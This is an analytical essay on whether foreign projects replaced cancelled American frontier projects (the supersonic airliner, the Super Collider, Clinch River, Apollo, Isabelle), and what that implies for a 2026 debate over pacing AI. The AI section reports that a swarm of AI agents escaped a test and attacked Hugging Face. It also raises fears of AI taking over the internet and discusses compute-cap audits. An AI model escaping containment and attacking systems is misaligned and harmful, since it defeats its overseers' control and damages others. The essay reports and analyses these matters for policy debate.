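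ln(13.6 ÷ 1.8) ÷ ln(40 ÷ 1.8) = 2.02 ÷ 3.10 ≈ 0.65

The LHC multiplied the old collision-energy record by about 7.6, and the Super Collider would have multiplied it by 22. Measured in TeV, the LHC achieved only 31% of the increase planned for the Super Collider. On a logarithmic scale, its share was 44% when it reached 7 TeV in March 2010 and grew as its energy rose.

The delay depends on which completion date for the Super Collider one uses. The LHC began running well beyond the Tevatron's energy in March 2010, about 14 years after the original date of 1996, 12 years after the 1998 date, ten and a half years after the date set in 1991, and a little over seven years after the final estimate of the end of 2002. Seven years is the fairest figure for that step. But the LHC did not reach 13 TeV until 2015, more than 12 years after the end of 2002, and no machine has yet reached the Super Collider's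 planned 40 TeV, which is already a delay of 24 years since the end of 2002. Scientific American's *Particle physics faces its next great decision—and its next frontier* puts the proton stage of CERN's proposed successor at more than twice the Super Collider's energy, but if it starts in the 2070s, the delay will be around 70 years.

The LHC made up for part of its lower energy with higher luminosity. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, give a rule of thumb that ten times the luminosity is worth about twice the energy. They combine the two in a formula for a proton collider's effective energy, in TeV:

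effective energy ≈ (collision energy ÷ 7)^0.6 × (luminosity ÷ 10³⁴)^0.2

The formula divides by 7 because a proton's constituents share its energy. It gives 0.16 for the Tevatron of the 1990s, about 1.5 for the LHC at 13.6 TeV and its design luminosity, and about 1.8 for the Super Collider, whose design luminosity was a tenth of the LHC's. On this measure, the share recovered rises to 0.92. Palmer and Gallardo warn that effective energy is not well defined and is useful only for very broad comparisons, so the result is a more reliable guide to the direction of the correction than to its size.

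The LHC's upgrade could take it past the Super Collider's design on this measure. *High energy particle colliders* (Shiltsev, 2012) gives the upgrade's goal as five times the original luminosity, which puts the formula's result at about 2.1. But this compares a 2030 machine with a 1980s design, and physicists would probably have upgraded the Super Collider too. More collisions also cannot produce a particle that is too heavy for the machine. GAO told Congress in 1993 that the Super Collider might find things the LHC could not, AIP reported. Physicists still don't know whether there was anything to find between the two energies.

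The Higgs boson, at 0.125 TeV, could be found with far less than the 40 TeV planned for the Super Collider. Fermilab records that the Tevatron's physicists saw hints of it in their own data in March 2012, four months before CERN announced the discovery. Judged by the particle that physicists most wanted to find, the LHC recovered the whole frontier, only later. The announcement came a little over two years after the LHC's first 7 TeV collisions. If the Super Collider had started at the end of 2002 and needed as long, the discovery would have come in early 2005, about seven years sooner.

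### The airliner

For speed, the previous record is the Mach 0.85 of ordinary jets, the target is Boeing's Mach 2.7, and Concorde cruised at about Mach 2.04:

ln(2.04 ÷ 0.85) ÷ ln(2.7 ÷ 0.85) = 0.88 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 0.76

The second check is the time a passenger saves. Ignoring take-off and landing, the time for a given distance is proportional to one divided by the speed, and Concorde saved about 85% of the time that Boeing's aircraft would have saved. It also arrived about two years before Boeing's aircraft was due. (The Tu-144's Mach 2.35 would raise the share to 0.88, but only for its seven months of passenger service.)

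Concorde therefore scores better than the LHC on both share and delay, but hardly any of its score is a response to the American withdrawal, because it had already passed Mach 2 when Congress stopped the SST. If the calculation starts from the speed Concorde had already reached, its later advance is zero, and the whole step from Mach 2.04 to 2.7 was lost. If Llewellyn Smith was right to doubt that European governments would have paid for the LHC alongside the Super Collider, most of the LHC's 0.65 is a real recovery. If the LHC would have gone ahead anyway, the cancellation contributed no more to it than to Concorde.

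Concorde's advance also did not last. Since 2003 the fastest airliners have again flown at about Mach 0.85, so the share recovered, measured by what a passenger can buy, is now zero. Boom's planned Overture, at Mach 1.7, would raise it to 0.60.

Speed was only part of what Boeing was trying to deliver. Airlines sell seats, and an aircraft's capacity to move people depends on how many it carries as well as how fast it flies. Multiplying the two gives a very different ranking:

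| Aircraft | Seats | Mach number | Seats × Mach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | 375 | 0.85 | 319 |
| Concorde | 100 | 2.04 | 204 |
| Tu-144 | 120 | 2.35 | 282 |
| Boeing 2707 (planned) | 298 | 2.7 | 805 |
| Overture (planned) | 60–80 | 1.7 | 102–136 |

The 747 was already in service in 1971, so it sets the previous record. Concorde falls below that record even in its densest layout, whose 128 seats would give 261. The share recovered is about −0.48, so Concorde did not advance this frontier. Counting time on the ground would make the comparison worse for Concorde, since a faster aircraft spends more of its day at airports.

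The reversal matters because size was central to the American plan. Measured by seats times speed, Boeing's aircraft would on paper have had two and a half times the capacity of a 747. Concorde recovered most of the speed but none of that added capacity. The measure doesn't suit every purpose, since Concorde's passengers paid to save hours, which a 747 could not offer. But the case for a large supersonic fleet depended on moving many people cheaply, and no follower came close to doing so. The LHC's position is more stable. Its share ranges from 0.31 to 0.92, but every measure puts it well above the Tevatron and short of the Super Collider.

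### Does 1993 show up in the long record?

Physicists often plot the energy of each new accelerator against the year it started. In King's 2000 version, the energy of proton colliders had grown tenfold every 13 years. His formula puts the trend at 10 TeV in 1997, 40 TeV in 2005 and 100 TeV in 2010. He wrote that the Super Collider's cancellation had hampered progress and that the LHC, then due in 2005, had already fallen behind. The LHC would have had to start in 1999 to stay on the trend.

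Palmer and Gallardo, also writing when the LHC was due in 2005, came to the opposite conclusion. They expected the LHC to continue the trend almost exactly and thought that the Super Collider would have arrived "a decade too early". Their line rises at practically the same rate as King's, but it goes back to the first machines of 1930 and runs lower, so it reaches 14 TeV later. The LHC actually reached 7 TeV about 15 years after King's line did and about nine years after Palmer and Gallardo's.

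Growth in the record collision energy slowed after 1986. The Tevatron reached 1.8 TeV that year and later 1.96 TeV, and it held the record until the LHC reached 2.36 TeV in late 2009, according to Physics Today's *LHC now world's most powerful collider* (2009). Before the LHC overtook it, the record had risen by only 9% in 23 years. From the Tevatron's 1.8 TeV to the LHC's 13.6 TeV, the record grew tenfold every 40 years on average. Had the Super Collider opened at the end of 2002, the average from 1986 to its opening would have been tenfold every 12 years, slightly faster than King's trend.

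Shiltsev also dates the slowdown to the early 1990s and links it to the end of two projects, the Super Collider and the Soviet UNK. UNK would have roughly tripled the Tevatron's record if Russia could have finished it, so Congress was not responsible for the whole gap. Shiltsev adds that the field's aims were also changing, as new electron colliders were built to study known particles in detail at lower energies. Only four proton colliders have ever held the energy record, so one missing machine is enough to create an apparent break.

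AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) examines the same kind of data for sudden jumps ahead of the trend, so a slowdown like the one after 1986 would not count. It treats the data as one exponential trend and finds no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. A later AI Impacts post by Jeffrey Heninger, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, divides the record into three S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, running from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Heninger attributes the slow periods to diminishing returns from existing designs and the fast ones to new designs, and writes that factors internal to the technology can explain the pattern entirely.

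The gap between the Tevatron and the LHC only partly fits the explanation that physicists had exhausted the existing design. The LHC ended the gap by refining the Tevatron's technology, not by replacing it. Its magnets use the same superconductor, niobium-titanium, cooled to about 2 degrees above absolute zero instead of 4, which nearly doubles the field. The Super Collider needed a smaller improvement in magnets because its tunnel was so long, and the physicists who reviewed it in 1994 found no technical obstacle. The technology of the 1990s could probably have produced 40 TeV, but the project was stopped for political reasons.

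Heninger has a better case on cost. Accelerator energy, measured as the beam energy that a stationary target would require, rose by a factor of about a trillion between 1930 and the LHC. Palmer and Gallardo attribute half of that rise, on a logarithmic scale, to new ideas and half to spending, which grew about a millionfold. Spending could not keep growing at that rate. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) uses the LHC's cost of about $10 billion as its reference for what the whole world can afford, and the Super Collider was on course to cost more than that in 1990s dollars. Rising costs are a form of diminishing returns, and they made a cancellation more likely.

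The trend would have broken even if Congress had not voted to cancel the 40 TeV collider. Reaching 100 TeV by 2010 would have been needed to stay on trend, and nobody was building such a machine. The cancellation brought the slowdown forward and left the record at a third of the 40 TeV where it would otherwise have stalled.

### If the American projects had continued

These figures all assume that the cancelled projects would have delivered what their planners promised, on the last date they gave. But the Super Collider's completion date had been slipping by about a year every year. Its laboratory calculated that it could not finish the machine on $550 million a year in federal money, because overheads and inflation would use up most of the funds after 2000. Clinton's budget, as Rezendes told Congress, planned $551 million for 1995 and $591 million for 1997, then a jump to $812 million in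 1998 that future Congresses would have had to approve.

The Super Collider might have been delayed as the LHC was. In December 1993 CERN planned to start the LHC in 2002, and it reached 7 TeV in 2010. A similar delay of about eight years would have moved the Super Collider's completion from the end of 2002 to the end of 2010. In that case, the cancellation did not delay physicists in getting beyond the Tevatron's energy, although it still left them with 14 TeV instead of 40 TeV.

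The Super Collider might also have failed after several more years of spending. Suppose Europe would have dropped the LHC while the American project continued, and a later American failure would have left the Tevatron's record standing. Cancellation then secured 0.65 of the planned advance. Continuing the project would have risked that for a chance at the full advance, which was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 65%. If Europe would have built the LHC after an American failure, continuing looks better, since the worst outcome would have been a later LHC.

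Boeing's airliner was even more doubtful in 1971, with neither prototype finished. A slip like Concorde's, of more than four years, would have delayed it beyond 1982. Airlines might then have refused to buy it, as nearly all of them refused Concorde. The calculation counts the step from Mach 2.04 to 2.7 as a loss, but without buyers the airliner would not have carried any passengers at Mach 2.7.

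## Did other cancelled American projects find foreign successors?

Two cases, the airliner and the collider, are too few to show a pattern. The Clinch River breeder reactor, the Apollo Moon landings, and Isabelle, a particle collider on Long Island, can help test for one. Each was a publicly funded American project at the world frontier that the government ended or cut short while at least one other country was working in the same field.

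### Clinch River and the breeder reactor

Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can absorb a neutron and become plutonium, which is also a fuel. An ordinary reactor makes about six plutonium atoms for every ten fuel atoms that split. A breeder reactor is designed to make more than ten, so that it produces more fuel than it uses. It usually runs on plutonium, which releases about 25% more neutrons per split atom than uranium does, and the spare neutrons make new plutonium. This works best with fast neutrons, which water would slow down, so most designs are cooled with liquid sodium, although sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* estimates that such reactors can get about 60 times as much energy from uranium as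 ordinary ones.

Breeder reactors looked vital when governments thought uranium was scarce. In 1971 Nixon made the breeder the country's highest research priority, and the government planned a demonstration plant beside the Clinch River in Tennessee that would supply 350 megawatts (MW) of electricity. The largest fast reactor at the time, Fermi 1 in Michigan, had an output of 61 MW.

The estimated cost of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor rose from about $400 million in 1971 to more than $3 billion in 1981, and GAO's last estimate was $8 billion. President Carter opposed the project, partly because other countries could make weapons with plutonium from breeders. He called it "a technological dinosaur", but Congress kept funding it. President Reagan revived it in 1981. By then uranium cost about $25 a pound, and analysts estimated that the price would have to reach nearly $165 before a breeder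 could compete with an ordinary reactor. On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding.

The Soviet Union had already passed the design target with its BN-600 reactor in the Urals, which had been supplying 560 MW since 1980. Counting from Fermi 1's output, the share recovered is 1.27, meaning that the Soviet advance was larger than the one the Americans had planned. France went much further with Superphénix, a 1,240 MW reactor that was under construction when the Senate voted and started up in 1985. A smaller French reactor, Phénix, had shown that breeding worked. Its designers expected it to make 13% more fuel than it used, and the measured figure was 16%.

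Most of the followers later gave up:

- Germany finished a 327 MW reactor at Kalkar but never switched it on, and abandoned it in 1991. The site is now a theme park.
- Britain withdrew funding from its 250 MW prototype, which closed in 1994.
- France closed Superphénix in 1998 for political reasons, after it had operated very little in 13 years. In 2018 the government shrank a planned 600 MW successor, ASTRID, to between 100 and 200 MW, partly because commercial fast reactors were no longer a priority. A year later France's atomic energy commission shelved it.
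- Japan's 280 MW Monju started up in 1994, but a sodium leak caused a fire the following year. It ran again only briefly, in 2010, before the government decided to dismantle it.

These countries faced the same economics as the United States. Geologists had found plenty of uranium by the 1970s, and by the 1980s it was clear that breeder reactors would not compete with ordinary reactors for a long time. There is little sign that the American decision influenced other countries. France dropped its last large project in 2019, 36 years after the Senate vote.

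Russia, India and China continued to develop fast reactors. Russia's BN-800 entered commercial operation in 2016, and the country hopes to pour the first concrete for the larger BN-1200 by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *BN-1200 targeted for construction start in 2027* (2026). It is also building a 300 MW reactor cooled by molten lead. World Nuclear News' *Key equipment installed in BREST-OD-300 turbine hall* (2026) reported in October that two 95-tonne steam units were in place there. bne IntelliNews' *Russia plans to build nine fast neutron nuclear power units by 2042* describes the longer-term programme.

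India began building a 500 MW breeder in 2004 and expected to start it around the end of 2010, but it achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction only in April 2026, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. India has a particular reason to persist because it has abundant thorium and wants fast reactors to turn it into fuel. China wants to depend less on imported uranium. Sources disagree on the status of its 600 MW reactor, the CFR-600. *FR World Status* (Kriventsev, 2025), a survey presented at the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists it as operating since 2023, but bne IntelliNews' *Russia launches a revolutionary industrial-scale closed fuel cycle reactor* gives 2026 as the expected completion date.

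Even these programmes have not sustained the frontier France reached with Superphénix. The BN-800 is about two-thirds the size of Superphénix. The BN-1200, due in 2034, would be the largest fast reactor in operation, but its output of 1,220 MW would be about the same as that of Superphénix, which opened half a century earlier. The BN-600 is also a poor example of a breeder, because it runs mainly on enriched uranium and its operators have substituted steel for the uranium blanket in which it would breed plutonium.

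Clinch River is the only one of the five projects that a president wanted to stop largely because the technology was dangerous. In April 1977 Carter called for an indefinite deferral of commercial breeders. The Soviet Union opened the BN-600 three years later, France carried on with Superphénix, and India started up its first experimental fast reactor in 1985. India's new breeder is outside international safeguards, the inspections meant to check that plutonium isn't used in weapons. But Carter's example was unclear because Congress kept Clinch River going for six years after his appeal, so foreign governments could reasonably doubt that the United States had given up breeders.

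The United States is building a fast reactor again. TerraPower recently began building Natrium, which the World Nuclear Association lists at 311 MW, slightly smaller than the plant the Senate refused to keep funding.

### The Moon after Apollo

NASA planned ten Moon landings, ending with Apollo 20. In 1970, with its budget shrinking, it dropped the last three. Apollo 13 had to turn back that April, so six crews landed between July 1969 and December 1972. Unlike the other cancelled projects, Apollo had already achieved its main goal. The cancellation prevented three more landings by the mid-1970s and whatever might have followed them.

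The Soviet Union had been trying to land a cosmonaut on the Moon since 1964. Its rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, and engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground before launching it. All four test flights failed while that stage was still burning. On the second flight, on 3 July 1969, the rocket fell back and destroyed the launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The fourth took place in November 1972, two weeks before the last Apollo crew left for the Moon. Soviet leaders suspended the programme in 1974 and formally ended it two years later.

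It is unclear how much the American withdrawal contributed to the end of the Soviet Moon programme. The N1 rocket had never worked, which may be enough to explain it. The Soviet Union had also lost the race in 1969, and coming second was worth much less. But it launched two more N1s after that, so losing did not end the programme immediately. If Americans had still been landing on the Moon in 1974, Soviet leaders might have found it harder to cancel the programme. They put their money into space stations instead, where they were ahead.

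Only the United States has landed people on the Moon. Smith (2026), in *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon*, describes China's plan to do so by 2030. One rocket will carry three astronauts and another will carry the lander. The two craft will dock in lunar orbit, and two of the astronauts will go down to the surface. China plans three uncrewed tests first: the crew capsule in 2027, the lander in 2028, and a rehearsal of the whole mission in 2029.

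NASA wants to return astronauts to the Moon's surface before China lands its own there. Its Artemis programme originally aimed to land in 2024 and now aims for 2028. In April 2026 it sent four astronauts around the Moon, and in 2027 it plans to practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit. SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander, and NASA will wait for test results before choosing between them, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

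If NASA keeps to its schedule, the United States will be the first country to resume crewed Moon landings, 56 years after it stopped them. A Chinese landing in 2030 would come 58 years after Apollo 17. It would show that a follower can eventually rebuild an abandoned capability even if it had no programme under way when the leader stopped, but not that it can do so "nearly as fast". Serious competition from China has also made NASA hurry.

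### Isabelle

In 1974 an advisory panel recommended that Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, build a proton collider with superconducting magnets. The planned collision energy was 0.4 TeV, which the designers later raised to 0.8 TeV. New York politicians pushed through the funding before the magnets were ready. Construction began in 1978, and in 1981 production magnets failed before reaching the magnetic field the machine needed.

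CERN found a quicker way to look for the W and Z bosons. Isabelle was designed to collide two beams of protons, which need separate magnetic fields to circulate in opposite directions. Antiprotons have the opposite charge, so the same magnets can steer them round a ring one way while protons go the other. CERN used antiprotons to turn an existing accelerator into a collider, which began operating in 1981 at more than 0.5 TeV. CERN had found both particles by the summer of 1983. That July, the Department of Energy cancelled Isabelle after spending more than $200 million on it.

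CERN's success therefore did not result from Isabelle's cancellation and, if anything, helped cause it by making Isabelle look redundant. But CERN's machine did not fully replace Isabelle. It used antiprotons, which are hard to make, so it produced far fewer collisions than Isabelle would have.

The next advance in energy came in the United States, where Fermilab's Tevatron reached twice Isabelle's higher target in 1985. The Tevatron had been nearly ready when Isabelle was cancelled. Brookhaven later used Isabelle's empty tunnel for a collider of heavy atomic nuclei, which opened in 2000 and served a different branch of physics. Cancelling Isabelle also helped clear the way for the Super Collider, which the same 1983 panel preferred. When Congress cancelled the Super Collider in 1993, no American laboratory had a comparable machine to replace it.

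### The five cases compared

The table applies the same five tests to each cancellation. For Isabelle, the follower that passed the design target was American.

| Cancelled project | Did a follower reach the design target? | How late? | Under way before the cancellation? | Effect of the cancellation on followers | Did followers go further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | No. Concorde cruised at Mach 2.04, against a planned 2.7 | Concorde was two years early at its lower speed. Mach 2.7 is 48 years late so far | Yes, already flying | Probably small. It removed a competitor but may have cost some orders | No. Supersonic service ended in 2003 |
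| Super Collider, 1993 | Not on energy. The LHC reached 13.6 TeV, against a planned 40 | About 7 years for the LHC's first big step. 40 TeV is 24 years late so far | Planned but not funded | Probably made the LHC possible | In luminosity only |
| Clinch River, 1983 | Yes. The BN-600 supplied 560 MW, against a planned 350 | Not late. It had run since 1980 | Yes, already running | No clear effect | Yes, to 1,240 MW in 1985, then back to about two-thirds of that |
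| Apollo landings, 1972 | No | About 50 years so far | Yes, but the N1 had never flown successfully | Unclear. It may have made stopping easier | No |
| Isabelle, 1983 | Yes on energy, at Fermilab | Two years after the cancellation | Yes | Strengthened the case for the Super Collider | Yes, at Fermilab and then CERN |

In these cases, no other country started a new project to fill the gap the United States had left and then reached the design target. India and China started building reactors larger than Clinch River long after 1983, but the Soviet Union had already exceeded that size before the Senate voted. The LHC is the strongest example of a cancellation helping a foreign project, but it was already a ten-year-old plan that needed money.

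Having a programme under way did not guarantee success. Concorde and the BN-600 were already working when the Americans withdrew, so their builders mainly had to keep funding them. Results were mixed for projects whose machines did not yet work. CERN finished the LHC, but the Soviet Union abandoned the N1 and Russia later abandoned UNK.

Concorde and Superphénix also show that a foreign successor can advance a frontier without holding it. They had to compete with ordinary jets and ordinary reactors, which did nearly the same job more cheaply, and no airliner as fast or breeder reactor as large has yet replaced them. The collider energy record has never fallen back in this way. Physicists have no cheaper substitute for higher collision energy, and laboratories don't have to earn revenue from their colliders.

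### How the choice of cases affects the result

With only five cases, chance could explain why none led another country to start a replacement from nothing and complete it. Even if 45% of American cancellations led to such a replacement, a random sample of five would contain no such case about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These five are also not a random sample. Two are particle colliders, and the government gave up one partly to build the other.

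The selection rule also biases the list towards projects that were replaced, because it requires at least one foreign programme in the same field. That excludes Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by small nuclear bombs exploding behind it. The United States ended Orion in 1965 and no other country took it up, so few people now discuss it as a lost lead. A list that included all projects like Orion would contain many more cases in which nobody reached the target.

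Other cases would meet the rule and could change the balance. In 2022 Congress ended funding for the Versatile Test Reactor, a fast reactor for testing nuclear fuels and materials. Russia was already building the MBIR, a research reactor for similar work, which the World Nuclear Association expects to start in 2028. If it does, Russia will be another follower that finished a project it began before the Americans left.

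A different bias makes replacement look rarer than it might be for a more valuable technology. Governments tend to cancel projects whose value is in doubt, and the same doubts discourage other countries and buyers. Airlines turned down Concorde for much the same reasons that economists had opposed the American SST. Cheap uranium weakened the case for both Superphénix and Clinch River. When nobody continues work on such a technology, these doubts may be the reason, rather than the leader's restraint.

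The best test would be a project that the leading country stopped only because it was dangerous, while rival countries still expected to benefit from it. The Clinch River breeder reactor comes closest. Carter objected to it because he feared the spread of plutonium, but several other governments still believed they would need breeders and kept building them for years after he urged them not to. However, Carter also thought the plant was a waste of money, and by the time Congress agreed to stop it, the cost was reason enough.

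## What do the sides in the AI slowdown debate expect rivals to do?

An AI slowdown would come closer to that test than Clinch River did. Its proponents think AI is dangerous but also enormously valuable, and they assume rivals will keep wanting it.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

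The main competitors of Anthropic head Dario Amodei quickly agreed with his call for an AI slowdown. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right," and OpenAI head Sam Altman also said the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help.

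### How pacing differs from a pause or a cancellation

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government support because the law restricts some kinds of coordination between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised similar oversight at OpenAI.

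Under this plan, companies would keep training new models but take longer to make each one safe, whereas a pause would stop training for a time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

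Amodei still rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He proposed an American law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also accepts pacing and rejects a pause.

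Pacing is even further from what Congress did in 1971 and 1993, when its votes ended the projects and scattered their staff. A company that paces keeps its researchers, computers and customers, and can speed up again if a rival gets too close. Rivals would therefore still face an American competitor, which makes their situation different from CERN's in 1993.

### How much time a lead can buy

In January Amodei argued that others would carry on, but by September he thought American companies might slow down together. He still expected China to continue at full speed unless it agreed to a deal. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his conclusion that any American slowdown had to be "limited by the lead" over Chinese projects.

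Simple arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American companies are L months ahead, both sides have been advancing equally fast, and the Americans slow to a fraction f of their old speed. China draws level after T months:

T = L ÷ (1 − f)

If the American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half their old speed, China catches up in 12 months. In that time the companies make the progress they would otherwise have made in six months, so they gain six months for safety work. The sharper the slowdown, the sooner China catches up, but the time gained always equals the original lead.

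Amodei wants a year or two, and the American lead in research is only a few months by one estimate. On that estimate, his plan works only if China also slows down or the lead grows. He proposes to pursue both, through talks with China and measures to hold it back. The United States would refuse to sell China AI chips or the equipment for making them. American companies would protect their secrets better, and the government would crack down on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei backs three bills to restrict China's access to chips and chip-making technology.

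The limit may also be looser than the arithmetic implies. If Chinese developers make part of their progress by distilling American models, as some fear, slower American progress would slow them too. They would still catch up, but would then have to advance without better American models to learn from. No one can estimate the size of this effect without knowing how much of China's progress comes from copying.

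### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies dismissed the industry's fears as overblown or self-serving. The journalist Elliot Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

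Amodei gives recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down, but it is also the best argument for this view. If better AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow into a large one. Concorde's builders could be years late without making their next design harder to build. A country that let its rival start self-improvement first might never catch up, so the harm from a mistaken slowdown could be permanent.

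Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and warns that it would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He and Trump disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is. Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", and if he is right, slowing down risks the lead for nothing. Amodei thinks a company that wins the race may lose control of what it has built, in which case its country would gain little from getting there first.

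Amodei also argues that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are careful to avoid. Senator Mathias made a similar argument in 1970, that an American SST would be cleaner than a foreign one. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that OpenAI's repeated incidents are poor evidence that American companies are careful.

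The administration's position has been less fixed than Trump's slogan. During President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence recommends measures similar to his embedded evaluators. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Bessent criticised "alarmism" in early October but conceded that closer cooperation with China was desirable.

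### Could the United States afford to slow down?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought assumes that the safety case for slowing down holds and asks whether the United States could do so without losing to China. He argues that it could, because its real advantage is in compute, where he estimates it leads by about nine to one. He defines pacing as deliberately running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to put AI to use. A government could do this by capping the compute that companies use for research.

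More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. An American laboratory could therefore match a Chinese one's speed with only part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. The calculation above assumes equal speeds, which would no longer apply. The United States could slow down without being overtaken, as long as it moved at least as fast as China. Parrack argues that even if China drew level in research, the United States could run many more copies of its AI, both in the economy and in defence.

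He also doubts that going as fast as possible saves time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without better security, China could quickly erase much of the American lead by stealing the models.

Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs divided, the export controls that protect the American advantage might fail, or the United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind. His fallback argument, that America could run more AI, is the weakest part of the case. Having nine times as many AI workers is a great advantage if they are as good as China's, but much less of one if a Chinese system can do things that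 no number of American ones can.

A cap on research would also work only if companies could not secretly evade it. To check compliance, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project have proposed that a company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to improve its models and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, it would use 19% to improve its models and 51% to serve customers, leaving more for safety.

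Sorting the jobs is the hard part, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would apply the cap to any job that does this, though they admit many cases are borderline. Customers' conversations can also become training data, so part of the compute used to serve them would count towards the cap too.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to put a more durable agreement in place. They stress that they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

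Their year is longer than the few months' lead that American companies have. If the cap applied only to those companies and Chinese ones did not slow down, a Chinese laboratory could reach the intelligence explosion first, unless its shortage of compute held it back. Audits could help American companies trust each other, which would address one half of Amodei's original argument, but they would reveal nothing about China unless Chinese laboratories accepted them too.

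### How the proposal looks from China

According to Chinese experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), both the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop aim to preserve American technological dominance and contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the criticism serves Russia's interests, but Amodei's proposal partly supports it. He ties the length of the slowdown to America's lead and wants to keep export controls during negotiations, so China would be agreeing both to slow down and to stay behind.

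Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and a lead in September might be gone by October. A bigger American lead would allow more time for safety work, but it would also give China a stronger reason to act early. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

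Some signs suggest that China would discuss limits. Gold (2026) writes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi. Amodei thinks the US and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. Such a treaty would be a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down, because neither government has much to gain from bioterrorism and both have a great deal to gain from better AI.

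### What the history of halted technologies can add

The American SST and the Super Collider are not established examples in this debate. Writers who draw on history have mostly used broader sets of cases and asked different questions.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries have held back from technologies more often than people remember. The obscurity of Project Orion makes this plausible. Maas also accepts that some features of AI make restraint harder. AI already earns money and has military uses, and a government can hide a training run more easily than an 87-kilometre tunnel.

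A long list of unbuilt technologies shows that restraint is possible, but not how rivals respond when only one country holds back. It also mixes restraint for safety reasons with projects that were not worth the money, such as several countries' breeder reactors.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts examined a different fear. If everybody stopped developing AI for several years while chips kept improving, companies might use the better chips to leap ahead as soon as the pause ended, cancelling out much of the delay. Heninger searched several hundred records of how technologies had improved over time and found no good example of such rapid catch-up after an imposed pause. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than the number of records makes it look, because only technologies that were deliberately paused can test the fear, and such pauses are rare.

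His finding that catch-up is slow is good news after a worldwide pause, because the delay lasts, but if only one country stops, it means that the former leader may struggle to regain its place. The United States is still trying to return astronauts to the Moon more than 50 years after Apollo. Pacing should carry less of this risk than a full stop, since the companies would keep their staff and continue building models.

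## Do the conditions that decided the earlier cases hold for AI?

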